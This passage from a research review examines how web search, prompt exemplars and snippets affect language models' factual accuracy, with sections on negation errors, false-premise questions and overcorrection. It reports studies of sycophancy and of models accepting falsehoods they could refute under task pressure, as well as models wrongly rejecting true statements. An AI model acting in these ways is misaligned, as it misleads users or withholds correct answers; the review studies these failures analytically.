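Search made up for a large difference in model size on Natural Questions, where the 7-billion-parameter model with five Google paragraphs did better than closed-book Gopher, which is 40 times larger. On FEVER and StrategyQA, the small models gained little, and those with fewer than 7 billion parameters stayed close to chance. Retrieved text helps a weak model copy a name or a date, but it helps much less when the model can't reason about what the text implies.

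Lazaridou and colleagues also tested Gopher on 80 questions about events after its training ended. Search raised its score on these questions from 15.8% to 22.4%, and from 26.3% to 28.1% on the full set they came from. The gain was larger on the newer events, but Gopher still got most of those questions wrong.

### FreshPrompt's results

FreshPrompt produced much larger gains. Vu and colleagues tested it on FreshQA in April 2023 against the same models answering closed-book. They also scored Google Search alone, using the answer box as its reply, or the top snippet if there was no box. These are strict scores, and the overall column includes the false-premise questions, where FreshPrompt also helped.

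| System | All questions | Fast-changing | Slow-changing | Never-changing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google Search alone | 39.6% | 32.0% | 46.4% | 68.3% |
| GPT-3.5 | 26.0% | 4.0% | 15.2% | 58.7% |
| GPT-3.5 with FreshPrompt | 56.0% | 46.4% | 60.8% | 80.2% |
| GPT-4 | 28.6% | 12.0% | 4.0% | 64.3% |
| GPT-4 with FreshPrompt | 75.6% | 59.2% | 77.6% | 94.4% |

GPT-4 gained 47 points overall and more than 73 on slow-changing questions. It also scored 36 points higher than Google Search alone, so it did more than repeat the top result. Perplexity, a commercial service that then combined GPT-3.5 with the Bing search engine, scored 52.2%, slightly below GPT-3.5 with FreshPrompt.

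Part of the 47-point gain comes from how FreshQA scores replies. On the relaxed measure, which ignores minor errors, GPT-4 gained 31.4 points. The difference is clearest for questions with valid premises about events before 2022, most of which GPT-4 could already answer. FreshPrompt raised its strict score on these by 30.5 points but its relaxed score by only 9.9, so it mainly helped by keeping outdated or invented details out of replies. Across all questions, the gap between GPT-4's relaxed and strict scores shrank from 17.8 points to 2.2.

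The whole gain cannot be attributed to the snippets either, because FreshPrompt added snippets and exemplars together, while the closed-book models received neither. Exemplars alone had made PaLM's answers shorter and tidier, and they probably had some of the same effect here. Vu and colleagues did not test snippets without exemplars, so their results do not separate the two effects.

### Which ingredients mattered most

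Vu and colleagues measured the effect of changing one part of the prompt at a time. Their standard prompt for GPT-4 has ten search results and five examples.

| Version of FreshPrompt with GPT-4 | Strict accuracy, all questions |
|---|---|
| Standard | 75.6% |
| 1 search result | 61.4% |
| 5 search results | 70.6% |
| 15 search results | 77.6% |
| Without the answer box | 74.2% |
| Without the answer box, related questions and similar extras | 72.4% |
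| Snippet text only, oldest first | 74.8% |
| Snippet text only, Google's top results last | 74.0% |
| Snippet text only, random order | 72.4% |
| 15 exemplars | 74.6% |
| Longer answers in the exemplars | 73.0% |

Increasing the number of search results from one to 15 raised accuracy by 16.2 points, while no other change in the table moved it by more than 3.2. The gain from each extra result fell from about 2.3 points between one and five results to 1.0 between five and ten and 0.4 between ten and 15.

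Extra results helped most with facts that change. On fast-changing questions, accuracy rose from 40.0% with one result to 59.2% with ten, compared with a rise from 87.3% to 94.4% on never-changing ones. A model can compare several dated reports to work out which is current. The selection rule may also have lowered accuracy with one result. FreshPrompt keeps the newest results, so a one-result prompt contains the most recent item on the page, which may not be the most relevant.

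The other effects are small enough that chance could explain some of them. The test has 500 questions, so one percentage point is five questions. The model answered 12 fewer questions correctly with the snippets in random order than with the oldest first, and four fewer when the sources, dates and titles were removed. The two non-random orders did about equally well, which suggests that it is enough to avoid placing the best evidence arbitrarily.

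Accuracy fell by one point when Vu and colleagues used 15 exemplars instead of five, which fits the idea that a model needs only a few to learn the format. Longer answers in the exemplars lowered accuracy by 2.6 points. After reading the replies, the researchers thought the longer style might help with complex questions, but the strict score on multi-step questions fell from 66.7% to 60.2%. As with PaLM's step-by-step answers, the extra length left more room for false statements.

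### Snippets compared with full pages

A snippet is usually a sentence or two, often cut off in the middle. It can give a figure without the heading explaining what it counts, or report a law without mentioning that parliament has only proposed it. It also leaves out tables and the rest of the page, so the prompt won't include a correction made in the next paragraph. The advantage of snippets is that they are short. Ten fit easily into a short prompt, while twenty of the pages that Lazaridou and colleagues collected would come to about 41,000 words.

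Neither team tested the same model on the same questions with both snippets and full pages. The two teams also used different models and tests, so their headline results can't show whether snippets or full pages help more. *SealQA* (Pham, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) provides better evidence. The researchers wrote its questions so that a web search would return conflicting or unhelpful results. On the 254 questions in its SEAL-Hard version, GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from 2025, answered 15.0% correctly without search and 20.5% with ChatGPT's built-in search. When the researchers instead gave it a page that supported the right answer, it answered 48.0% correctly.

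The right page therefore helps a lot, but a search engine returns it along with other pages. Pham and colleagues mixed the right page with pages that looked relevant but did not contain the answer. With 12 such pages, GPT-4.1-mini answered 32.7% of the questions correctly, and with 30 it answered 29.5%. The accuracy of GPT-4o-mini, an older small model, fell from 24.0% to 3.9%. The prompts with 30 extra pages averaged about 70,000 tokens, and nearly all of them fitted within the models' limits, so the models failed to pick out the right page even when they could process all the text.

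This test is harsher than ordinary search, where several results often agree on the right answer, but it suggests that pasting in every page whole is a poor replacement for snippets. Cutting pages into paragraphs, as Lazaridou and colleagues did, keeps more context than a snippet without filling the prompt. A model can also use snippets to decide which page to open, if it can act more than once.

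### One search or several

FreshPrompt searches only once, so if the results lack the fact, the model cannot search again. In repeated search, the model writes a query, receives the results, and then either answers or writes another query. For the Ethiopian question, it could look up the emperor's name and the name of Yilma's mother, then search for both names together.

Self-Ask, an early version of this idea from 2022, uses examples to teach a model to split a question into simpler ones and search for each. On FreshQA with GPT-3.5, it scored 48.1% on multi-step questions, about the same as FreshPrompt's 47.2%, but only 52.2% on single-step questions, where FreshPrompt scored 68.7%. With GPT-4, FreshPrompt scored higher on both types. Self-Ask came with its own examples, so the comparison does not show whether the splitting or the rest of the prompt caused its lower scores.

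Developers now train models to search. On SEAL-Hard, FreshPrompt left GPT-4.1's accuracy almost unchanged, at 14.6%, while built-in search improved it. Pham and colleagues conclude that training a model to write and use its own searches works better than adding search results to its prompt. Built-in search may also use a different search engine and retrieve more of each page, so repeated searching is only one possible reason for the difference.

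| Model | Kind of search | SEAL-Hard without search | With search |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | Built-in | 13.8% | 11.8% |
| GPT-4.1 | Built-in | 15.0% | 20.5% |
| GPT-5-mini | Built-in | 16.9% | 60.2% |
| GPT-5 | Built-in | 37.8% | 63.8% |
| Qwen3-235B | FreshPrompt | 4.3% | 11.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | FreshPrompt | 22.4% | 11.0% |

The gains for the two GPT-5 models are far larger than the others, but they call for some caution. Pham and colleagues tested these models after publishing the questions and could not stop them from finding the dataset online. The older OpenAI models were also at a disadvantage, since SEAL-Hard includes 111 questions that the researchers kept because several models, including GPT-4.1, had repeatedly failed them.

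DeepSeek-R1 lost half of its accuracy with FreshPrompt, but the effect depended on the age of the facts. Its score rose by 5.4 points on questions about 2025 and fell by 20.8 points on questions about events before 2024. Search results helped when the model had no knowledge of its own and hurt when it already had a good chance of being right. On FreshQA, GPT-4 improved on old facts too, but FreshQA's questions were easier to answer from a page of search results.

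Repeated search also needs a stopping point. *Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?* (2026) tests agents, models that choose their own searches, on 100 difficult questions. Its procedure includes a final request for an answer, which the agent must give without using any tools. A reply with no line marked as the answer counts as wrong.

### What search adds to recent models

Laboratories rarely publish results for the same model with search on and off. OpenAI did so for its GPT-5 models in 2025, in two charts that cover prompts for long factual replies, OpenAI's *Average Hallucination Rate (Browsing Disabled)* and OpenAI's *Average Hallucination Rate (Browsing Enabled)*. The main reasoning model, gpt-5-thinking, which OpenAI describes as the successor to o3, had these rates:

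| Prompts | Browsing off | Browsing on |
|---|---|---|
| LongFact, concepts | 1.1% | 0.7% |
| LongFact, objects | 1.4% | 0.8% |
| FActScore | 3.7% | 1.0% |

Search removed between a third and three quarters of the errors, with the largest reductions where the model had made the most errors without it. The highest error rate for any model on the FActScore prompts was 37.7% with browsing off and 5.7% with it on, though the chart for browsing off includes two models that the other chart does not.

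Models make more errors on real questions than on these tests. In OpenAI's *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)*, 4.5% of gpt-5-thinking's claims were incorrect, and 4.8% of its replies contained at least one major error. The figures for o3 were 12.7% and 22.0%. Both models could search, so a good part of the improvement since o3 must have come from the model or how it uses search, rather than from access to search.

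OpenAI's later reports compare different models rather than the same model with and without search. When OpenAI introduced GPT-5.2 in December 2025, it reported that replies with errors were 30% less common than with GPT-5.1 in a test with a search tool available. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) measures errors on conversations that users had flagged as containing mistakes.

Public factuality tests often test models only with search or only without it. *SimpleQA Verified* (2025), a corrected selection of 1,000 questions from SimpleQA, tests models without tools, so it provides a closed-book baseline. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) covers both conditions but uses different questions for each. Its closed-book set has 2,104 questions with answers in Wikipedia, and its search set has 1,884 questions that are hard to answer from memory. On the search set, every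 model uses the same search engine and controls how often it searches.

| Model | Closed-book set | Search set | Average searches per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 76.4% | 83.8% | 3.39 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 63.2% | 63.9% | 3.64 |
| GPT-5 | 55.8% | 77.7% | 4.28 |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 30.6% | 73.2% | 3.98 |
| GPT-5 mini | 16.0% | 67.9% | 3.97 |
| Grok 4 Fast | 15.8% | 67.3% | 4.74 |

The two scores in each row come from different questions, so the difference between them does not measure the gain from search. The researchers removed from the search set every question that Gemini 2.5 Flash could answer without searching, and from the closed-book set every question that any of five open models could answer. They report one comparison on the same questions, which were two-step questions built from Wikipedia. Gemini models available at the time scored 30% on them with search off and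 38% with it on.

The table is more useful for comparing models. Across the 15 models tested, closed-book scores range from 15.8% to 76.4%, but search scores only from 60.0% to 83.8%. A model that has memorized few obscure facts can still do fairly well with search, much as the small model with Google paragraphs beat closed-book Gopher in 2022. Searching more often did not guarantee a better score. Grok 4 Fast made the most searches but scored 16.5 points lower than Gemini 3 Pro, which came first with 3.39 searches per question.

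The largest gains from search in recent tests are on news. In *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries*, Suzgun, Shen and colleagues (2026) asked six chatbots 2,100 multiple-choice questions over two weeks in February 2026. The questions came from BBC articles published the same day in six languages. On the English questions, the models they tested both ways scored 51% to 61% without search and 89% to 97% with it. Grok 4 gained the most, going from an average of 12.2 wrong answers out of 25 questions a day without search to 0.8 with it.

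The multiple-choice format raises these scores. Each question had five options, so guessing would give 20%, and a model can often rule some out. On one day in April, Suzgun and colleagues asked questions both with and without the options. Average accuracy was 86.9% with them and about 70% without, but the ranking of the models stayed the same.

The study also used three AI models to sort the 1,497 errors the chatbot made with search on by cause. In 38.8% of cases the chatbot had found nothing relevant or not enough, and in another 32.7% it had found a source on the right topic that gave different details. In only 3.3% had it found the right source and misread it. All three models agreed on just over half of the errors, so the exact shares are uncertain, but search failures were far more common than reading failures.

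In 2022, the retrieved text usually contained the answer, but Gopher usually failed to give it. Recent models have largely overcome this weakness on simple questions about the news, and their accuracy is now limited by whether the search finds the right page. On SealQA's harder questions, GPT-4.1 still failed more than half the time even with the right page in its prompt.

The benefit varies with language because it depends on what the search returns. Accuracy on Hindi questions was 79.3%, compared with at least 88.9% in each of the other five languages. Search raised GPT-5's accuracy by only 15 points in Hindi, about half its gain in English. Chatbots answering in Hindi cited English Wikipedia more often than any Hindi news outlet, and English sources sometimes gave different figures. For example, a BBC Hindi article put Indians at 7% of the world's merchant sailors, while English sources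 on shipping gave 10 to 12%. Part of the gap also arises because BBC Hindi publishes more local stories, and the chatbots answered questions about those less accurately in every language.

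## A direct test of exemplars and snippets on false and true statements

FreshPrompt's results do not separate the effect of exemplars from that of snippets. *Investigating and Addressing Hallucinations of LLMs in Tasks Involving Negation* (Varshney, Raj and colleagues, 2024) tested the two separately on one model, using false statements and their true counterparts. Exemplars helped the model reject false statements but also led it to deny some true ones. With snippets, the model accepted more false statements, though its replies about true ones suffered little harm.

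### The 300 openings

The researchers collected basic facts about science, geography, sport and other subjects, and inserted "not" into each one to make 150 false openings, such as "Saturn is not the second largest planet in our solar system because". The same facts without the "not" gave 150 true openings. The instruction asked the model to complete the opening with factually correct information, so the right reply to a false opening is to rebut it rather than complete it.

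The researchers graded the replies themselves, counting a reply to a false opening as correct if it pointed out the error and gave the true fact. A reply that accepted the opening but elsewhere contradicted itself with correct information counted as partly hallucinated. They also tried Bard, Google's chatbot at the time, as a grader. It marked 44% of replies as correct, close to the researchers' figure of 46.7% for LLaMA-2.

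| Replies to false openings | LLaMA-2 | Vicuna-v1.5 | Orca-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 46.7% | 22.0% | 40.0% |
| Partly hallucinated | 14.0% | 19.3% | 20.7% |
| Hallucinated | 39.3% | 58.7% | 39.3% |

All three are open models with 13 billion parameters built on the same base model, so the gap between Vicuna and LLaMA-2 probably comes from post-training. The errors involved basic facts. For example, LLaMA-2 explained that chickens do not lay eggs because they are mammals and give birth to live young. But it got nearly everything right on the true openings.

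### Five changes to the prompt

Varshney and colleagues then tried five measures on LLaMA-2. Their bar charts have no printed values, so the table gives only the direction of each effect compared with the bare prompt.

| Measure | What the researchers added | False openings | True openings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cautionary instruction | "Note that the prompt can be misleading as well" | Fewer hallucinations | More errors |
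| Exemplars with "not" | The instruction and four exemplars, all with "not" in the opening | Fewer hallucinations | More errors |
| Balanced exemplars | The instruction and eight exemplars, half of them with "not" | Fewer hallucinations | More errors, but relatively few |
| Self-refinement | A second request, to rewrite the first answer and correct anything false | Fewer hallucinations | Slightly more errors |
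| Snippets | Text from two Bing results, with the opening as the query | More hallucinations | Little or no harm |

### How exemplars helped with Saturn and failed with snakes

Given the bare prompt, LLaMA-2 replied that Saturn is not the second largest planet because it is the sixth largest. It may have confused size with position, since Saturn is the sixth planet from the Sun. With the cautionary instruction and the "not" exemplars, it replied that Saturn is the second largest, gave its diameter and named Jupiter as the largest. None of the exemplars mentions Saturn or Jupiter, so the model must have had the fact already. But one of them, which opens with "Neptune is not wider than Earth because", does show how to object, since its answer begins "I must correct the statement".

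The "not" exemplars also led LLaMA-2 to contradict a true statement. It had correctly completed "Snakes are reptiles because" by describing cold-bloodedness, but with the exemplars in the prompt, it replied that snakes are not reptiles because they have no legs or external ears.

The choice of exemplars may explain this. Each set of four contained two false openings with rebuttals and two true ones with ordinary completions. For example, the answer to "Australia did not win the 2011 cricket world cup because" repeats the opening and adds that the team went out in the quarterfinals. The exemplars therefore included openings to accept as well as reject, but every opening contained "not", so the model had no example of how to complete an affirmative statement like the one about snakes. Its reply has the same form as the cricket answer, a negated sentence followed by a reason.

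The balanced set fills the gap. It has four openings about Neptune and four matching ones about cricket.

| | False, so the answer rebuts it | True, so the answer completes it |
|---|---|---|
| With "not" | "Neptune is not wider than Earth because" | "Neptune is not narrower than Earth because" |
| Without "not" | "Neptune is narrower than Earth because" | "Neptune is wider than Earth because" |

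In this set, whether the model should object depends only on whether the opening is true, not on whether it contains "not", so the model has no easy shortcut to copy. Varshney and colleagues found that including openings without "not" made only a slight difference to false openings but limited the damage to true ones, and they judged this the best measure overall. The model still made errors. Given "Golf balls are not smaller than basketballs because", it replied that a golf ball is 4.2 centimetres across and a basketball 2.5.

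The exemplars may not have caused all the denials, because they were always given together with the cautionary instruction, which also caused denials on its own. When told that the prompt might be misleading, LLaMA-2 replied to a true statement about ice that there might be a mistake, and that ice is denser than water. Varshney and colleagues did not test exemplars without the instruction, so it is unknown how much each contributed. Self-refinement had a similar weakness. In most cases where it turned a right answer into a wrong one, the model had inserted a "not".

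### How snippets misled the model about the Sun

Without exemplars or snippets in the prompt, LLaMA-2 rejected the false statement "The Sun does not emit light because" and explained that nuclear fusion produces the Sun's light. With two snippets in the prompt, it answered that the Sun is an ordinary star and cannot produce light on its own.

Bad search results are an unlikely explanation. Varshney and colleagues print the snippets for two other false openings, and both sets contradict the opening. The search for "Metals are not a good conductor of heat because" returned chemistry pages saying that metals are good conductors because they have free electrons. The search for "Jupiter is not bigger than Earth because" returned results including a NASA page saying that eleven Earths would fit across Jupiter's equator. The researchers do not report how often the snippets contradicted the opening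 across all 150 openings.

Their explanation is that extra text pushes the model to respond to the prompt as it stands, even when the prompt is misleading. This is plausible, since a passage about a subject followed by an unfinished sentence looks like an exercise in explaining something from a source. They did not test it, but adding unrelated text of the same length would show whether the content of the snippets mattered or whether any added text would have the same effect.

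On true openings, the snippets helped less than the grades suggest. When LLaMA-2 completed "Golf balls are smaller than basketballs because" with snippets, it described golf balls as size 5 balls with a circumference of 68 to 70.5 centimetres. Those are the figures for a soccer ball. A golf ball measures about 13 centimetres around. The researchers marked the reply correct because it accepted a true opening, but it would have failed under FreshQA's strict scoring.

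### What the experiment can and cannot establish

LLaMA-2 completed nearly all the true openings correctly without help, so the experiment can show whether exemplars or snippets harm these completions, but it can show hardly any benefit. For true openings, "snippets helped" should therefore mean only that they did little damage. Snippets are most useful for recent or obscure facts, and these openings contained almost none.

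Every false opening in the test also contains the word "not", and its true counterpart is the same sentence without it. A program that rebutted every opening containing "not" and completed all the others would score 100% on both halves without knowing any facts. The balanced exemplars discourage this shortcut, but the test could not detect a model that used it. Adding true openings with "not" and false ones without it would solve the problem.

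Negation causes errors even when the prompt assumes nothing false. Varshney and colleagues asked the three models for five facts about each of 30 famous people, with and without requiring a negation in every fact. Requiring negation raised the error rate from 25.8% to 59.2% for LLaMA-2, from 26.2% to 72.0% for Vicuna and from 42.0% to 60.0% for Orca-2. For example, LLaMA-2's output without the requirement stated that the cricketer Virat Kohli won the ICC Cricketer of the Year award in 2017 and 2018, but its output with the requirement stated that he had never won it. Some of the failures on false openings may therefore come from difficulty with negation rather than from a tendency to accept false premises.

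GPT-4 had the same difficulty. In another task, models had to write a true sentence from a few keywords, including "not". Given "8, not, Oxygen, Atomic Number", GPT-4 wrote that the atomic number of oxygen is not 8. It made errors on 60% of these items, compared with 72% or 73% for the three smaller models.

The balanced exemplars have a slight advantage because they leak the answer to one test item. One of their answers states that India won the 2011 cricket World Cup, and one of the test openings is "India did not win the 2011 world cup of cricket because". A single item out of 150 cannot have changed the result. A larger reason for caution is that all five measures were tried on only one model, from 2023.

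### Later tests of negation

Seo, Moon and Lim (2025), in *The Impact of Negated Text on Hallucination with Large Language Models*, built a test in which the word "not" didn't signal that a statement was false. GPT-4o inserted a single "not" into statements from existing tests, making true statements false and false ones true. After checks by GPT-4o and by hand, 1,950 pairs remained. Four small models then judged whether each statement was a hallucination. The table covers the 1,200 pairs from one source, half of them true, with two exemplars in the prompt.

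| Model | Accuracy without "not" | Accuracy with "not" | True statements with "not" judged true, of 600 | False statements with "not" judged false, of 600 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 52.4% | 48.5% | 78 | 504 |
| Llama-3-8B | 73.6% | 50.7% | 186 | 422 |
| Mistral-7B | 63.0% | 51.4% | 39 | 578 |
| Qwen3-4B | 58.3% | 42.0% | 37 | 467 |

Guessing would score 50%. The models scored about the same or worse because they labeled most statements containing "not" as false, including the true ones. Mistral correctly labeled nearly all the false statements but labeled only 39 of the 600 true statements as true.

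Balanced exemplars did not fix this. With four exemplars, covering true and false statements with and without "not", the models correctly judged between 43.3% and 50.8% of the statements with "not". Step-by-step reasoning did not consistently improve the results either. The balanced set's success with LLaMA-2 may therefore not extend to other tasks, although Seo and colleagues tested only models with 4 to 8 billion parameters.

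The small models in this test rejected statements containing "not", while LLaMA-2 accepted more than half of the false openings containing "not". A difference in tasks could explain this, since Seo and colleagues asked models to judge a finished sentence, and Varshney and colleagues asked them to complete an unfinished one.

*This is not a Disimprovement* (2025) reports modest gains from adding warnings about negation and instructions to adopt a persona to the prompt. These additions raised overall accuracy by up to 3.17 points over the strongest competing prompts, and by much more on some items. Within a family of models, accuracy depended more on a model's attention to negation words than on its size.

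### Search raised GPT-4's score on false premises

On FreshQA's false-premise questions, search helped GPT-4 a great deal. These are strict scores from April 2023.

| Model | No search | Self-Ask | FreshPrompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 25.8% | 12.9% | 36.3% |
| GPT-4 | 33.9% | 50.0% | 71.0% |

FreshPrompt more than doubled GPT-4's score, while Self-Ask halved GPT-3.5's. Google Search alone scored 11.3%, since an answer box or top result rarely addresses a question's assumptions. GPT-3.5 with Self-Ask scored barely higher, which is consistent with it mostly repeating the search results.

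Vu and colleagues found that, under relaxed scoring, GPT-4 without search already pointed out 66.9% of the false premises, and FreshPrompt raised this by only 8.1 points. Most of the 37.1-point gain under strict scoring therefore came from removing false or outdated details from rebuttals that GPT-4 could already make. Snippets led LLaMA-2 to accept more false premises, but they did not have this effect on GPT-4. GPT-4's strict score rose with more snippets, from 62.9% with one search result to 75.0% with 15.

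### Model, exemplars or wording

Both teams searched with the user's exact words, so the query cannot explain why their findings differ. The number of search results is also a weak explanation, because LLaMA-2 was given two and GPT-4 did well with one. The remaining possible explanations are the strength of the model, the exemplars and the wording of the task.

Model strength is the best-supported explanation. With Self-Ask, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 used the same exemplars and search engine, but GPT-3.5 lost 12.9 points while GPT-4 gained 16.1. To benefit from a snippet that contradicts a question's premise, a model has to detect the conflict and point it out instead of answering. LLaMA-2, which is weaker than both, seems to have failed at one of these steps.

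The exemplars probably matter as well. A few of FreshPrompt's exemplars have false premises, so they show how to use a snippet to rebut a question's premise. Self-Ask's exemplars show how to split questions, and Varshney and colleagues supplied snippets without any exemplars. Replacing Self-Ask with FreshPrompt raised the false-premise score by 23.4 points for GPT-3.5 and 21.0 for GPT-4, but it also changed the number and format of the search results, so the whole gain can't be attributed to the exemplars. Neither team tested LLaMA-2 with both snippets and rebuttal exemplars, or GPT-4 with snippets alone, and those two tests would settle the matter.

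Wording can matter a great deal even when the model and the facts stay the same. "He didn't" can be a natural answer to a FreshQA question. But a sentence that ends in "because" is naturally completed with a reason, and to rebut the claim, the model has to break off the sentence it was instructed to finish. The strongest evidence about wording comes from research into why models accept falsehoods that they could refute.

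### Why models accept falsehoods they could refute

Models also lean toward agreement on questions about health. In *Evaluating Large Language Models for Health-related Queries with Presuppositions*, Kaur, Choudhury and Pruthi tested InstructGPT, ChatGPT, GPT-4 and Bing Copilot on true and false health claims. The models rarely contradicted true claims, but they agreed with 23 to 32% of false ones. Bing Copilot agreed with false claims even though it could search the web.

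Varshney and colleagues attribute this habit to sycophancy, the tendency of a model to favour the user's apparent view over the truth. Lack of knowledge is another possible cause, because when they asked LLaMA-2 directly whether each opening was factually correct, it was right only 62.7% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

Yuan, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Whispers that Shake Foundations*, kept only facts that a model could state when asked directly, so ignorance could not explain its later errors. They then changed a detail in each fact, such as moving Einstein's Nobel Prize from 1921 to 1920, and built questions that assumed the false version. On 4,004 such questions about films, Llama-2-13B gave the true detail in 24.3% of its replies. It scored 100% on the direct questions because the researchers had selected the facts that way. They counted a reply as correct only if it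 contained the true detail, so a reply that said only "That is not right" would have been marked wrong.

The 4,004 questions cover about 1,000 facts, each asked in four different wordings. Llama-2-13B scored 52.1% with one wording, 42.1% with another, and only 2.3% and 0.8% with the other two. Because the facts were the same each time, differences in knowledge can't explain the gaps between these scores.

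Xu and Ma (2024), in *DecoPrompt*, give examples of how small the change in wording can be. Asked who invented the "ZeroGravity Boot", Llama-2-13B replied that no such thing exists. A prompt that began "Among many, Alexander Whitley holds the distinctive identity of the inventor" produced an admiring biography. When the prompt instead described Whitley as "known far and wide" for the invention, the model again objected. Xu and Ma found that models tended to hallucinate more when they found the wording of the prompt itself less predictable. They measured this with

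PE(s) = −(1/m) Σᵢ log p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁)

where x₁ to xₘ are the tokens of the prompt s. A high value means that the model gave low probabilities to the words it was reading. Their method paraphrases a prompt several times and uses the version with the lowest value, which reduced hallucinations on both of their test sets.

Yuan and colleagues looked for the cause inside the model. They studied attention heads, small components in each layer of a model that move information from one token to another. To measure the influence of one head, they followed three steps:

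1. Run the false question and record the output of every head, along with the probability of the true answer, P(O).
2. Replace the false detail with a placeholder such as "XX", run the question again and record the heads' outputs.
3. Run the original question once more with the chosen head's output taken from step 2 and all the others held at their values from step 1. This gives a new probability, P′(O).

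The head's influence is P′(O) − P(O). A large positive value means the head's response to the false detail was making the true answer less likely. A few heads, mostly in the early layers, had far more influence than the rest.

The researchers then switched off the most influential heads at the position of the false detail. With 15 heads off, about 1% of the total, Llama-2-13B's score on the film questions rose from 24.3% to 59.0%. With randomly chosen heads off instead, the score was 23.9%, so the choice of heads mattered. On questions about prizes, the score rose only from 4.8% to 24.3%, so most replies were still wrong. The procedure also requires knowing in advance which words are false, so it is more useful as evidence about the cause than as a remedy.

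### Recent models can know and still not correct

Newer models are much better at correcting a false premise in a plain request. In *Knowing but Not Correcting*, Chen, Lin and colleagues (2026) used Claude Opus 4.6 to help write 300 requests with false premises, and tested eight models on them in early 2026. When each request stood alone, the models corrected between 80.0% and 99.0% of the premises.

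The researchers then added the details of an ordinary writing task to the same requests, including who the user was, what format and length the text should have, and a remark discouraging extra commentary. For example, when DeepSeek-V3.2 was asked without these details to describe the Tesla Model S "when it first launched in 2008", it replied that the car reached customers in 2012. When the request came from someone writing a literature review who wanted formal prose in a set format, the model accepted 2008 and wrote the text.

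| Model | Corrected when the request stood alone | Gave in at least once in up to ten versions of the task | Gave in with all the task details combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 96.3% | 89.6% | 30.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 93.7% | 84.0% | 60.0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 80.0% | 82.9% | 58.3% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 92.0% | 81.2% | 50.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 99.0% | 31.0% | 4.0% |

Chen and colleagues emphasize the figures in the third column, which count only premises that the model had corrected in the plain request. On that measure, a model fails if it accepts the premise even once in ten attempts. The last column comes from a separate experiment on all 300 premises and is closer to what a user would see in a single request. Four of the five models still stated a falsehood as fact in 30 to 60% of cases, compared with 5% or fewer in the plain request.

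The user's background made almost no difference. Across six models, a remark discouraging extra commentary added 10.1 points on average, and a length limit added 8.9. Lack of space is not the main reason length limits have this effect, since Gemini gave in on 39.5% of premises with a limit of 3,000 words and on 14.7% with no limit, in otherwise identical prompts. A limit may instead signal that the user wants a finished product. Stronger instructions had stronger effects. Gemini gave in on 97.3% of premises when the prompt asked it to state everything as fact without caveats, which is less surprising because that instruction all but tells the model not to object.

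Varshney and colleagues instructed LLaMA-2 to complete an opening, which is a mild form of the same pressure. A request to write a summary from search results with no commentary is another. In both cases, the model has to depart from the task to correct the premise.

To find out whether the models had detected the errors, Chen and colleagues examined 134 false premises that Qwen3.5-9B corrected in plain requests but accepted within a task. They measured how improbable the words of the false claim were under the model in each setting, and the two sets of values were closely correlated (r = 0.96). In the early layers, attention to the claim was only about 0.6 times as strong when the model went on to accept it as when it corrected it. In later layers, attention was at least twice as strong, but by then the model's internal state had already moved toward compliance. The researchers conclude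 that the model registers the error but does not act on it.

The correlation alone is weak support, because true statements can also contain improbable words and the analysis included no true claims for comparison. In a more persuasive experiment, the researchers averaged the difference between the model's internal states when it corrected a premise and when it complied, then added that difference to a middle layer while the model was replying. The model then corrected 58.2% of the 134 premises, up from 0%. In a smaller comparison, a random change of the same kind raised correction only to 10%. An average over many unrelated premises cannot supply the launch date of a particular car, so the model must have had much of the knowledge it needed.

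An instruction to check the facts, which anyone can add to a prompt, did much less. It raised the correction rate to 20.5% for Qwen3.5-9B but barely changed it for LLaMA3.1-8B, which scored 38.1% with the instruction and 39.6% without it. The change to Qwen's internal state also lowered its accuracy on a test of general knowledge and reasoning from 77.6% to 61.0%. All 300 premises in the benchmark are false, so the results do not show whether either measure would also make a model reject true statements, such as that snakes are reptiles.

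## Overcorrection: rejecting statements that are true

When a prompt leads a model to reject more false premises, the model may have become better at distinguishing false premises from true ones, or it may only have become more likely to object to any premise, whether true or false. The second change causes overcorrection. For example, LLaMA-2 denied that snakes are reptiles.

### Sensitivity and the threshold for objecting

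Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study perception, separates the two changes by treating each decision as a comparison between evidence and a threshold. Here the evidence is anything in the model's processing that points to a false premise, and the model objects when the total exceeds the threshold. A useful fact in the prompt can widen the gap between the evidence that false premises produce and the evidence that true ones produce. A warning can lower the threshold without changing the evidence.

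The calculation needs two rates. The hit rate H is the share of false premises that the model rejects, and the false-alarm rate F is the share of true premises that it rejects. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Sensitivity or Criterion?*, give the standard formulas for sensitivity, d′, and for the threshold or criterion, c:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ × [z(H) + z(F)]

The function z turns a rate into a position on a bell curve. It gives 0 for 50%, about 1 for 84% and about −1 for 16%. If d′ is zero, the model rejects true and false premises equally often. A positive c means the model tends not to reject premises, and a negative c means it tends to reject them. The formulas assume that the evidence varies equally for true and false premises.

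This table uses invented figures to illustrate the difference.

| Prompt | False premises rejected (H) | True premises rejected (F) | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bare | 50% | 10% | 1.28 | 0.64 |
| With a warning | 74% | 26% | 1.29 | 0.00 |
| With a relevant fact | 63% | 5% | 1.98 | 0.66 |

The warning would rank first on a test with only false premises, but it hardly changes d′, which measures how well the model distinguishes true premises from false ones. With the warning, the model rejects about a quarter of true premises. Providing the relevant fact helps the model both reject false premises and accept true ones.

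Dong and colleagues studied a similar decision, whether a model should use a tool. On one test, gemma-2-9b and Phi-3.5-mini had almost the same accuracy when averaged over the two kinds of example (0.65 and 0.64), but gemma-2-9b rarely called the tool and Phi-3.5-mini called it most of the time. The researchers also altered some models' internal activity to make them act more often, and trained copies to imitate the altered versions. The training shifted the copies' criterion but did not significantly change their sensitivity. Accuracy rose where a model had acted too rarely and fell where it had acted too often.

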